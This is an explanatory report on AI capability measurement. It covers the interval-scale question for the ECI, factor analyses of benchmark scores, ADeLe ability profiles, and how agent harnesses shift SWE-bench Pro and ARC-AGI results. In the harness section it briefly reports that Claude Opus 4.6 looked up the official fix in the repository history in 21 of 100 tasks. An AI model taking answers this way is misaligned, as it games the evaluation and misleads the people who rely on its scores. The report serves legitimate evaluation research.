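According to Epoch AI's FAQ, the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This would make it an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, on which equal steps always represent equal amounts. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability, including the ECI, has this property.

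The argument begins with the S-shaped curve in the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% worth three. These values come from the choice of curve rather than from the scores, and other curves can fit the data just as well. Lewis points to a check in the Rosetta Stone paper, in which a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the original curve.

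Lewis considers this a minor problem in practice because different curves would give much the same overall picture. The larger concern is that the benchmarks change along with the models. If new benchmarks separate models more sharply than old ones, the same real improvement produces a larger rise in scores. The fit can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

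The dispute affects Epoch AI's prominent finding that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that growth in METR's time horizons also sped up that year. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. The acceleration could therefore be partly due to the new tests. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the slopes would also be steeper if the fit had properly corrected for the change.

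In Lewis's view, even a perfect scale of test performance would show only who has more ability, not how much more. If one person gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't mean they are 50% better.

Epoch AI qualifies its claim by adding in its FAQ that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI, and that a slope on an ECI chart means nothing by itself. The link with time horizons also shows that distances on the scale have some predictive value, whatever they measure. One reader replied to Lewis that even temperature took many years to get a settled scale, and that engineers manage with models that predict concrete outcomes. Another wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis. Lewis accepts that the ECI is closer to a true scale than some absurd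 transformation of it would be.

The argument undermines a claim that one model's lead over another is twice as large as some earlier lead, but not the claim that the model ranks higher.

### The same ranking with different distances

The distances matter in practice for estimating how fast the price of using AI models has fallen after accounting for their growing capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) does this by combining 21,024 list prices with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The scale is separate from the ECI but uses a similar method, and the two have a correlation of 0.93 across 504 models.

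Ten older benchmarks link the early and recent models on Zhu's scale. Six of them turned out to behave differently for models released in different years, even when the models had the same estimated capability. This could mean that some models had trained on the questions, although models from different years also differ in other ways. Zhu then fitted the scale again without the six. The order of the 496 models in the comparison hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the estimated fall in prices from January 2025 to July 2026 became much slower:

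| Treatment of uncertainty about capability | Annual price fall with all ten benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Take each estimate as exact | 59% | 32% |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average of similar models | 53% | 30% |
| Draw many plausible values for each model | 40% | 29% |

The difference between the two columns could be due to chance under the last treatment, which Zhu had chosen in advance, but not under the other two. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct.

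The price estimates changed because the distances between models changed, not because prices did. With all ten benchmarks and each estimate taken as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost about 2.7 times as much. Without the six benchmarks, it cost about 1.6 times as much. The models on sale improved by roughly 1.5 standard deviations in both cases, but the calculation assigned about half as much value to that improvement in the second case.

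A rank correlation of 0.998 across 496 models still allows a typical shift of about nine places. That matters little across the full list, but it could rearrange the entire top ten. Shifts at the top may be smaller than average, because leading models have more test results and Zhu can estimate their capability more precisely.

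## What one dimension leaves out: Epoch's analysis of benchmark scores

The ECI describes each model with one number, which fits most benchmark scores well but cannot explain why two models with the same ECI lead different tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which Greg Burnham wrote in late 2025, looks for patterns that remain after accounting for general capability. It starts with the launch of Gemini 3, when Google published a table showing the model in first place on nineteen benchmarks. Although Google chose the tests, it would be surprising for one model to lead nineteen benchmarks if they measured unrelated skills.

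### Principal component analysis

Burnham used principal component analysis (PCA), a method for summarising many measurements with a few. In the usual version, each test score z says how far a model is above or below the average model, in standard deviations. PCA then looks for the weighted sum

component = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation. The result is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The weights come from the data, and unlike those in the Intelligence Index they can be negative.

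With only two tests, say coding and mathematics, the result is simple. If scores on them are positively correlated, the first component gives both a weight of about 0.71. The second gives coding 0.71 and mathematics −0.71, so it measures how much better a model is at coding than at mathematics. Take three imaginary models:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
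| P | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Q | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| R | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 | −0.71 |

An index based on the first component ranks P, Q and R as equal, although Q leads in coding and R in mathematics. If the correlation between the two tests across all models is r, the first component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the total variance, or 90% at r = 0.8. The second component accounts for the other 10%, but it alone determines which of the three models leads each test.

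### The data and its gaps

PCA needs a score for every model on every test, but the data behind the ECI, which then covered 39 benchmarks, has many gaps. Burnham kept only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best score across its effort settings. Burnham then filled each gap with the average score of the five most similar models, giving more weight to the closer ones. These averages use the ln(s / (1 − s)) scale from the ECI formula, where differences near 0% and 100% count for more.

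Filling in missing scores this way probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than it is. If a model is unusually bad at vision but nobody has tested it on vision, the average of its neighbours' scores will make it look normal. The method could also exaggerate how similar models in the same family are. When most of a Claude model's neighbours are other Claude models, its missing scores will be estimated mostly from theirs.

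### General capability and "Claudiness"

The first component is the general factor, the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores across benchmarks. It carries about half of the variance, whereas with 20 unrelated tests each component would carry only about 5%. Burnham lists the twelve benchmarks that matter most to this component. Their weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a model can raise its value on the component by improving on any of them, much as with an ordinary average.

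To see which components are more than noise, Burnham compared their sizes with those from random data of the same shape, a check known as parallel analysis. The first component passed easily, the second was on the borderline, and the rest looked like noise. These are the largest weights in the second:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
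| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will fall | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks than at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham showed the weights to a colleague, who recognised the profile as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all from Anthropic: two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. They included both GPT-5, one of the strongest models of the time, and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, because the second component does not measure overall strength.

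The component is borderline and could be due to chance, but Burnham considers it credible because it fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, cite the component as a sign that one number cannot fully describe a model's abilities. They also observed that Claude models were strong at coding and weak on images, but this observation comes from largely the same data, so it does not independently confirm the component.

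The finding describes models up to late 2025, and results from October 2026 fit it less well. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index launched, Claude Opus 5.5 led on the academic questions of HLE-Diamond, while models from Google and Moonshot led two of the agentic tests.

### The general factor in newer data

The first component has held up better. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026), who also wrote the price analysis in the previous section, used Artificial Analysis' scores from July 2026. Across 96 combinations of model and effort setting with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first component explained 79.4% of the variance and was the only one to pass parallel analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also used Artificial Analysis data and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

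According to Zhu's summary, earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors, partly because they used different rules for deciding when a factor counts. A 2023 study found three factors across 29 language models, a 2024 study found a general factor across 591, and a 2026 study found eight factors across 60.

Zhu asked whether four benchmarks of paid or agentic work form a factor of their own, and was not looking for a Claude component. The four did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. They did group together when Zhu adjusted for release dates and extracted three factors anyway, and this grouping loosely resembles the agentic side of Burnham's second component.

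Zhu also hid each of the four benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a set of three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better with the linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but worse with methods based on decision trees. So the scores probably have some structure beyond the general factor, but not much.

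Explaining 77% of the variation still leaves a typical error of almost half a standard deviation on each test. This error hardly matters when comparing a very weak model with a very strong one, but it can easily change the order of two models with similar averages.

### Agreement over time, disagreement today

Correlations between pairs of tests also point to a general factor. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. A value of 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Across 15 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one test therefore predicts its rank on a test in another category almost as well as on a test in the same category.

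However, these correlations may say little about today's leading models, because many of the tests cover models released years apart. Suppose nine models come from three different years:

| Year of release | Order on test 1 | Order on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| 2024 | D, E, F | F, E, D |
| 2022 | G, H, I | I, H, G |

On both tests, every model from 2026 beats every model from 2024, and those beat every model from 2022. The formula for the rank correlation is

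ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. In each year, two models move by two places and one stays where it is, which adds 8 to S. With S = 24 and n = 9, the correlation is 0.8, higher than Epoch AI's median. Yet among models from the same year the correlation is −1, and the best current model on one test is the worst current model on the other.

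METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and these models would rank in much the same order on almost any test. In a shorter summary of the study, Epoch AI notes that time horizons correlate highly with FrontierMath scores even though current models differ on the two. The correlations are also imprecise, since some pairs of tests had only about five models in common.

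Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting from each score the part that the model's release date predicts. The first factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. One factor still dominated after the adjustment, so the general factor is probably more than a by-product of comparing old models with new ones.

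Another way to remove the effect is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this with four older tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer reads this as a possible sign of specialisation, but warns that the samples are too small to confirm it. With four models and four tests, random scores would give a first component of roughly 60%, so the 64% is not good evidence for or against a general factor. Several of the tests were also close to saturation by then, so the remaining differences between the models were mostly small and partly due to chance.

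### One deep ability or many separate ones

PCA shows that scores rise together, but not why. Burnham describes two possible explanations, which he calls deep and contingent. In a deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In a contingent world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all the abilities at once.

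AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. By contrast, early large language models learned to predict ordinary text and then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

A simple calculation shows how a contingent world can produce a strong general factor. Suppose each score is the sum of a general trend, the same for all tests, and a part that is specific to the test and unrelated to the others. The correlation between any two tests is then

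r = variance of the trend / (variance of the trend + variance of the specific part).

If the trend shared by all benchmarks has three times the variance of the part specific to each one, the correlation between two benchmarks is 0.75, close to Epoch AI's median. This holds even if the trend consists only of developers working harder on everything each year. Comparing models from the same year would not rule out this kind of explanation, because a developer with more money can work on more abilities at once.

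Psychologists draw a similar distinction. They have known since 1904 that scores on different mental tests correlate, and Krakauer separates this statistical fact from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. Some psychologists accept the correlation but reject the claim about its cause, for instance because they think different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes.

For language models, size is another possible cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from a leaderboard of open-weight models and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. This result fits either explanation, since a larger model could have more of one ability or have learned more separate skills.

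Burnham sees the second component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Google's lead of about ten points on Vals AI's tax test could be a similar case. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries might be stronger evidence, since it would be less necessary if one kind of training improved everything. But the specialised training might still carry over to other work.

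A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for. If its scores followed the general factor, that would favour the deep explanation. Burnham points out two problems with this test. Outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, so they cannot be sure which benchmarks are unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, so the well-known unusual ones are not a fair sample.

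Epoch AI has since built a test that comes close. Its *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 positions, each with a single best move. The positions are newly generated, but a developer could still train a model to play chess. *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) uses the same format with a variant of another well-known game, which Epoch AI has kept secret. A model trained specifically for chess should gain much less on the secret game than one that is better at planning in general. A collection of such tests could settle the question, though one game is not enough.

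A direct experiment would be to train copies of one model on different kinds of work and then test every copy on every kind. Each copy should improve at all of the work in a deep world, but mainly at the work it practised in a contingent world.

The answer affects how well an index score predicts performance on work outside the index. In a deep world, a high score suggests that a model will do well even on a task that nobody has tested. In a contingent world, it mainly reflects the tasks that developers chose to work on, and, as Burnham puts it, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for."

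### Four abilities instead of one

The limits of a single scale are easiest to see when people take the same tests as models. Skilled people from outside the relevant field score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, no better than guessing, while science graduates score 98% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Many models show the opposite pattern. Under the ECI formula, whoever has the higher capability should score higher on every benchmark, so the formula cannot reproduce both results.

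In September 2026, researchers extended the ECI to four abilities and included nine levels of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights, one for each ability:

expected score = S-curve(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − difficulty).

Each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities and each a is the benchmark's weight for it. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

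| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human level |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and office work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Largely saturated tests | Unknown, since the newest models never took them |

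The extended version, which has four abilities, predicts held-out scores much better than a one-ability version and also better than a three-ability version. However, the one-ability version had to fit people and models on the same scale, and a single number works worst when it has to cover both. The improvement therefore shows that people and models have different profiles, but not how much four abilities would help in comparing the leading models with one another.

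The data also include only 6% of the possible scores, or about six per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on older ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently on agentic work. The four abilities are a plausible description, but other descriptions may fit the data about as well.

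Summing abilities also lets a strong one make up for a weak one, as in a weighted average. The researchers tried a version in which a task requires all of its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

### Rating the tasks instead: ADeLe

All these methods infer abilities from differences between models. The ADeLe Team, researchers with a competing method, points out that an ability all models share, or all lack, causes no differences in their scores and so never appears as a factor. If every model reads English equally well, PCA will not detect an ability to read English, even if every test depends on it. A single dominant factor therefore does not mean that models have only one ability.

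The group's alternative starts by rating what tasks demand. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) defined 18 scales, most of them for kinds of reasoning, attention and knowledge. A language model rates how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. Its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. The researchers then tested 15 models on 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks.

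A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other weaknesses from distorting the result, the researchers count only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher than the level being tested. A model's profile depends only on its own answers, whereas its ECI can shift when Epoch AI adds other models.

One of the models, a small version of DeepSeek R1 with 14 billion parameters, has abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales. Its scores on four tests that supposedly measure reasoning look contradictory until one compares the demands:

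| Test | Demands | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reasoning levels of 0 to 2 | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | More reasoning than GSM8K | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Reasoning levels of about 4 to 5 | 13.3% |

The model's low score on OlymMATH Hard reflects the limits of its reasoning, while its errors on GPQA come more from gaps in its knowledge. A total score would hide this difference. Zhou and colleagues also found that none of the 20 benchmarks measured exactly the abilities its makers intended. For example, MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, mostly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text.

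The ratings can also predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Zhou and colleagues measured how often a question the model got right had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, where 50% is chance. The average was 84% for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for unfamiliar tasks and 75% for unfamiliar benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be the same measure rather than the share of correct predictions, since the result for GPT-4o on familiar tasks was 88.2%.

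ADeLe has not yet been updated for the models in current rankings. The 15 models tested with it date from early 2025 or before, its questions are text only, and few of the questions reach the highest level of demand. Long agentic tasks, which now make up much of the Intelligence Index, would also need new grading methods. A buyer can use the profiles of 18 abilities to rank models only after someone has rated the demands of the buyer's own work.

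## One model in different harnesses: SWE-bench Pro and ARC-AGI

A model's score on an agentic test depends partly on the harness, but methods such as principal component analysis treat each benchmark score as a fact about the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. It scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a shared harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software. This 9.5-point gap is almost twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the shared harness. If both scores were sound, the harness would matter more here than the choice among those six models, but only the 45.9% score has a known source.

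### Where the two scores come from

SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can fix bugs and add features in real software. Its public set has 731 tasks, and the reference solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across four files. A model solves a task if its changes pass tests that the original code failed and don't break anything that worked before.

The 45.9% comes from Scale Labs, which made the benchmark. Its *SWE-Bench Pro* lists Opus 4.5 at 45.89%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.6 points, in the open-source harness SWE-agent. Scale Labs allows 250 turns with no cost limit, except for entries shown in grey, which had 50 turns and a cost limit.

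The 55.4% is much harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues took it from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, but Morph's page no longer includes a result for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Quesma (2026), a software consultancy, repeated the figure in a chart in April, describing it as self-reported and citing Scale's leaderboard as the source. In October that leaderboard had no entry for Claude Code. The tasks and limits used for the 55.4% result are therefore unknown, and the two scores are not a matched pair.

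Augment Code made a better comparison in February 2026, when it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on the same 731 tasks. The model solved 49.75% of them (Joobandi, 2026, *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*). But Augment Code sells Auggie, a rival to Claude Code that came first in the comparison, and Joobandi does not give the turn limits. Joobandi also reports that Auggie solved 17 more tasks than Claude Code, although the difference in percentages corresponds to 15.

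Other teams have run Opus 4.5 in other harnesses. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, used Terminus-2, a shared harness that gives the model only a command line. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) tested a custom harness of that name. The two sources differ slightly on the score that Anthropic itself reported:

| Harness for Claude Opus 4.5 | Source | Score |
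|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.75% |
| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Anthropic's own | Anthropic, as cited by CAIS and *Confucius Code Agent* | 51.6% or 52.0% |
| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Confucius Code Agent | *Confucius Code Agent* | 54.3% |
| Claude Code | Unknown | 55.4% |

With Joobandi's figure, the gain from Claude Code over SWE-agent shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.9, which is less than the spread among the six leading models. If the two runs were independent, the 3.9-point gain would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could be due to chance. Both runs used the same tasks, so comparing the results task by task would give a more precise answer.

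The harness probably still matters on this benchmark, since the scores with a known origin span 8.4 points. But a developer's own harness is not always the best. Opus 4.5 did about as well with the bare command line of Terminus-2 as in Anthropic's own run. It also scored 5.5 points higher in Terminus-2 than in SWE-agent, another shared harness. Some of that difference may come from the task limits, because CAIS stopped each task after 100 minutes rather than after a set number of turns.

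### How a harness changes the result

Zhang and colleagues describe an agent's run as a loop. At step t the run has a state sₜ, which includes the full record so far and any stored notes. The harness turns this state into the text that the model reads, c(sₜ), and the model responds with an action:

aₜ ~ π(· | c(sₜ)).

Here π is the model, treated as a probability distribution over possible actions, and "~" means the action is drawn from that distribution. The harness carries out the action, collects the result and updates the state. The model never has access to sₜ itself, so two harnesses that construct c differently give the same model different information.

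An agent's success on large software projects depends heavily on whether the right code enters its context. Joobandi describes a SWE-bench Pro task about password hashing in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. A text search easily finds the high-level functions, and most agents stopped there, but the fix belonged in a low-level function. Auggie found that function with a searchable index of the whole project. Morph's product WarpGrep instead uses a second model to search the files in a separate context and return only the relevant passages. In Morph's own tests, WarpGrep raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points and cut the cost of running Claude Opus 4.6 by about 16%.

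Giving an agent more tools does not necessarily help. Zhang and colleagues cite the web-hosting company Vercel, whose agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after Vercel cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2. Each tool's description takes up space in the context, and each tool gives the model another chance to choose wrongly.

The harness must also parse the output to determine whether the model has given a final answer, called a tool or written something unusable. If a model writes a correct file edit in the wrong format, the file doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues list one case in which a new context format and new tool definitions raised a model's coding score about tenfold. The original score must have been 10% or less, so the old format was probably blocking most of the model's work.

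Retries matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the run. The probability of finishing is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

If the harness catches half of these errors and lets the model try again, the probability rises to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. The speed of the correction also matters. Zhang and colleagues use "control lag" for the number of steps between the harness detecting an error and the model receiving a correction, during which the model may build on a faulty result.

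A long run can produce more text than the model can read at once. According to Morph, Scale's analysis attributed 35.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures to this problem. Summarising older text makes room, but the summary can omit a requirement that the model needs 100 turns later. Keeping the full text avoids that loss until the space runs out, though important details may be hard to find among old command output.

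Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes stopping rules for an older set of coding tasks. A model may use 2 million tokens (word fragments) of new input and output, plus 20 million tokens of stored text that it rereads. A model that exceeds either limit must submit its work as it stands. A low limit hurts a slow, careful model more than a fast one, so changing the limit can change models' rankings as well as their scores.

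Some custom harnesses add checks before submitting an answer. Migdał and Grabowski, in *Compare harnesses, not models*, audited the coding platform Blitzy, which can spend hours or days studying a project before it writes a specification, changes the code and tests the result. Blitzy scored 66.5% on SWE-bench Pro, while OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4. Migdał and Grabowski examined nine tasks that Blitzy solved and GPT-5.4 did not, and found that most of GPT-5.4's attempts were nearly right but failed on details. Blitzy paid for the audit. Its system also uses far more computation than an ordinary run, so better software alone does not explain the 8.8-point difference.

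A harness can also bring in a second model. Claude Code hands some actions to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the coding benchmark SWE-rebench suggests that this affects Claude Code's rank relative to Opus 4.5 running alone.

Finally, a harness can give the model access to the answer. The original SWE-bench Pro test environments contained each project's full history, including the official fix. SWE-agent hid this history, but a simpler successor, mini-swe-agent, did not. Morph cites a report from March 2026 in which Opus 4.6 looked up the fix in 21 of 100 tasks. The maintainers of mini-swe-agent closed the report within a week, but Scale has not published which version it used for its leaderboard. A higher score in mini-swe-agent could therefore partly reflect copied answers.

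### Different harnesses, different leaders

If a better harness raised every model's score by the same amount, rankings would stay the same. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are a counterexample:

| SWE-bench Pro run | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent (Scale Labs) | 59.1% | 51.9% |
| Terminus-2 (CAIS) | 50.5% | 56.7% |
| Scores reported by the developers | 57.7% | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads by 7.2 points in one shared harness and trails by 6.2 in the other. Chance probably doesn't explain leads of this size in opposite directions. But the two tests may also have differed in their time limits and in the model's access to a project's history, so the harness may not explain the whole reversal. Still, the results show that using one harness for every model does not guarantee a ranking that another tester would reproduce.

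CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding software. GPT-5.4 rose from 50.5% to 54.7%, and two smaller versions gained much more:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

The full model leads nano by 13 points in Terminus-2 but by less than three in Codex, so a buyer who saw only the Terminus-2 scores would overestimate the larger model's advantage in Codex. Perhaps OpenAI trained all three models on Codex's tools, and the larger model adapts more easily to unfamiliar ones.

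Models sometimes keep the same ranking when the harness changes. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* tests how well models answer questions about a codebase. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8% in Codex and 36.3% in mini-swe-agent, while Opus 4.6 scored 33.3% in Claude Code and 30.0% in mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.4 leads by 7.5 points when each model runs in its developer's harness and by 6.3 points when both run in mini-swe-agent, so most of its lead does not depend on Codex.

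Mixing the two kinds of result in one ranking is riskier. On the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's cheaper model, scored 31.2% in Claude Code and ranks above Opus 4.6 in mini-swe-agent. *Confucius Code Agent* reports a similar case on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.7% in the custom harness, while Opus 4.5 scored 52.0% in Anthropic's. When both models ran in the custom harness, Opus 4.5 scored higher.

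Scale's own SWE-bench Pro leaderboard also mixes harnesses. Its top five entries, including Opus 4.6 (51.9%), ran in mini-swe-agent, and the others, including Opus 4.5 (45.9%), ran in the older SWE-agent. The change of harness does not seem to have exaggerated the improvement between these two models, since the gap is 6.0 points on Scale's leaderboard and 5.3 points in the CAIS runs, which used Terminus-2 for both.

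In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led that leaderboard with 61.5%. Morph also lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic measured itself. Scale has not tested Opus 5.5, so no one can tell how much of the 28-point difference comes from the newer model and how much from the different harness. An older model, GPT-5.2 Codex, scored 56.4% in OpenAI's run and 41.0% in Scale's, which gives some idea of how much the harness can matter.

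On 22 September Scale released a second version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 validated tasks. The model now works offline, and its result is graded in a fresh environment. Scores on the new version are not comparable with those on the original 731 tasks.

### Custom harnesses on ARC-AGI

Harnesses also affect scores outside coding. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a model sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid. In late 2025 the start-up Poetiq built a harness around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it if it fails. In testing by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, this system scored about 54% at roughly $31 per task. Gemini 3 Pro alone had scored about 31% at $0.81 per task.

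Poetiq's system solved 1.7 times as many puzzles for about 38 times the money. Each solved puzzle cost around $57 instead of $2.60. This kind of checking also works best when the task supplies examples with known answers, which a model writing a legal memo doesn't have.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. Its technical report describes a harness that researchers had built specially for such games. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from near zero to near complete on one game but still scored zero on another. The harness apparently supplied something that the first game required and the second did not. Judged by the first game alone, the model would appear to have learned to explore unfamiliar environments in general.

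ARC Prize's official ARC-AGI-3 ranking excludes harnesses made for the test because they can contain their designers' understanding of the games, and the test is supposed to measure how well the model works the games out for itself. A separate community ranking accepts these harnesses. One objection to the exclusion is that the line between a model and a harness is partly arbitrary. Developers increasingly train models to plan, check and revise on their own, and such a model may do internally what Poetiq's software does from outside. The rule would then allow a method when it is built into the model but exclude the same method when it is in a harness. Testing a harness on new games would help show whether it is generally useful or only fits the published games.

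### Comparing models or comparing products

A shared harness is a natural choice for comparing models because no model gets better tools, a better prompt or looser limits than another. It can still favour a model that is already familiar with those conditions, as the Codex results suggest. At worst, a poor shared harness hides an ability altogether. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 did far better at reproducing scientific results in Claude Code than in the benchmark team's own harness. The team declared the benchmark solved after also correcting some grading errors.

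Running each model in its developer's own harness tests the product that people use. A company choosing between Codex and Claude Code has little reason to care how their models would do in mini-swe-agent. But if Codex wins, the result doesn't show whether OpenAI has the better model or the better harness, which a company needs to know if it plans to build its own harness around one of the models.

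SWE-bench, the older benchmark on which SWE-bench Pro builds, has two kinds of ranking. One accepts any system, from a simple loop to one that makes several attempts and reviews them. The other, called Bash Only, is for comparing language models. The software developer Simon Willison said that using one prompt for every model is important for fairness, but pointed out that it leaves the quality of the different harnesses unmeasured.

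Artificial Analysis also separates the two kinds of harness. Its Intelligence Index uses shared harnesses such as Stirrup, while its Coding Agent Index uses developers' own software, such as Claude Code and Antigravity. Gemini 4 Neon ranks higher on the Coding Agent Index, but the two indices contain different tests, so the difference in rank does not measure Antigravity's effect. Google's SWE-sweep results, in which Neon scored three times as high in Antigravity as in a shared harness, are more direct evidence of that effect.

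Zhang and colleagues accept both approaches, provided that testers disclose the harness. They propose a "harness card" that lists the tools, context rules, retry rules, limits and checks used for each score, along with what the harness records and what it allows the model to do. They concede that disclosure might not stop a developer from picking the harness that gives its model the highest score, but disclosure would have prevented the confusion over the 55.4% figure.

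They also reject the idea that better models will make the problem disappear. They argue that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, and that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing them. The evidence from SWE-bench Pro is mixed. Opus 4.5 matched Anthropic's own result with only a command line, but GPT-5.4 gained four points from Codex. Experiments that run several models in each of several harnesses can test the claim more directly.

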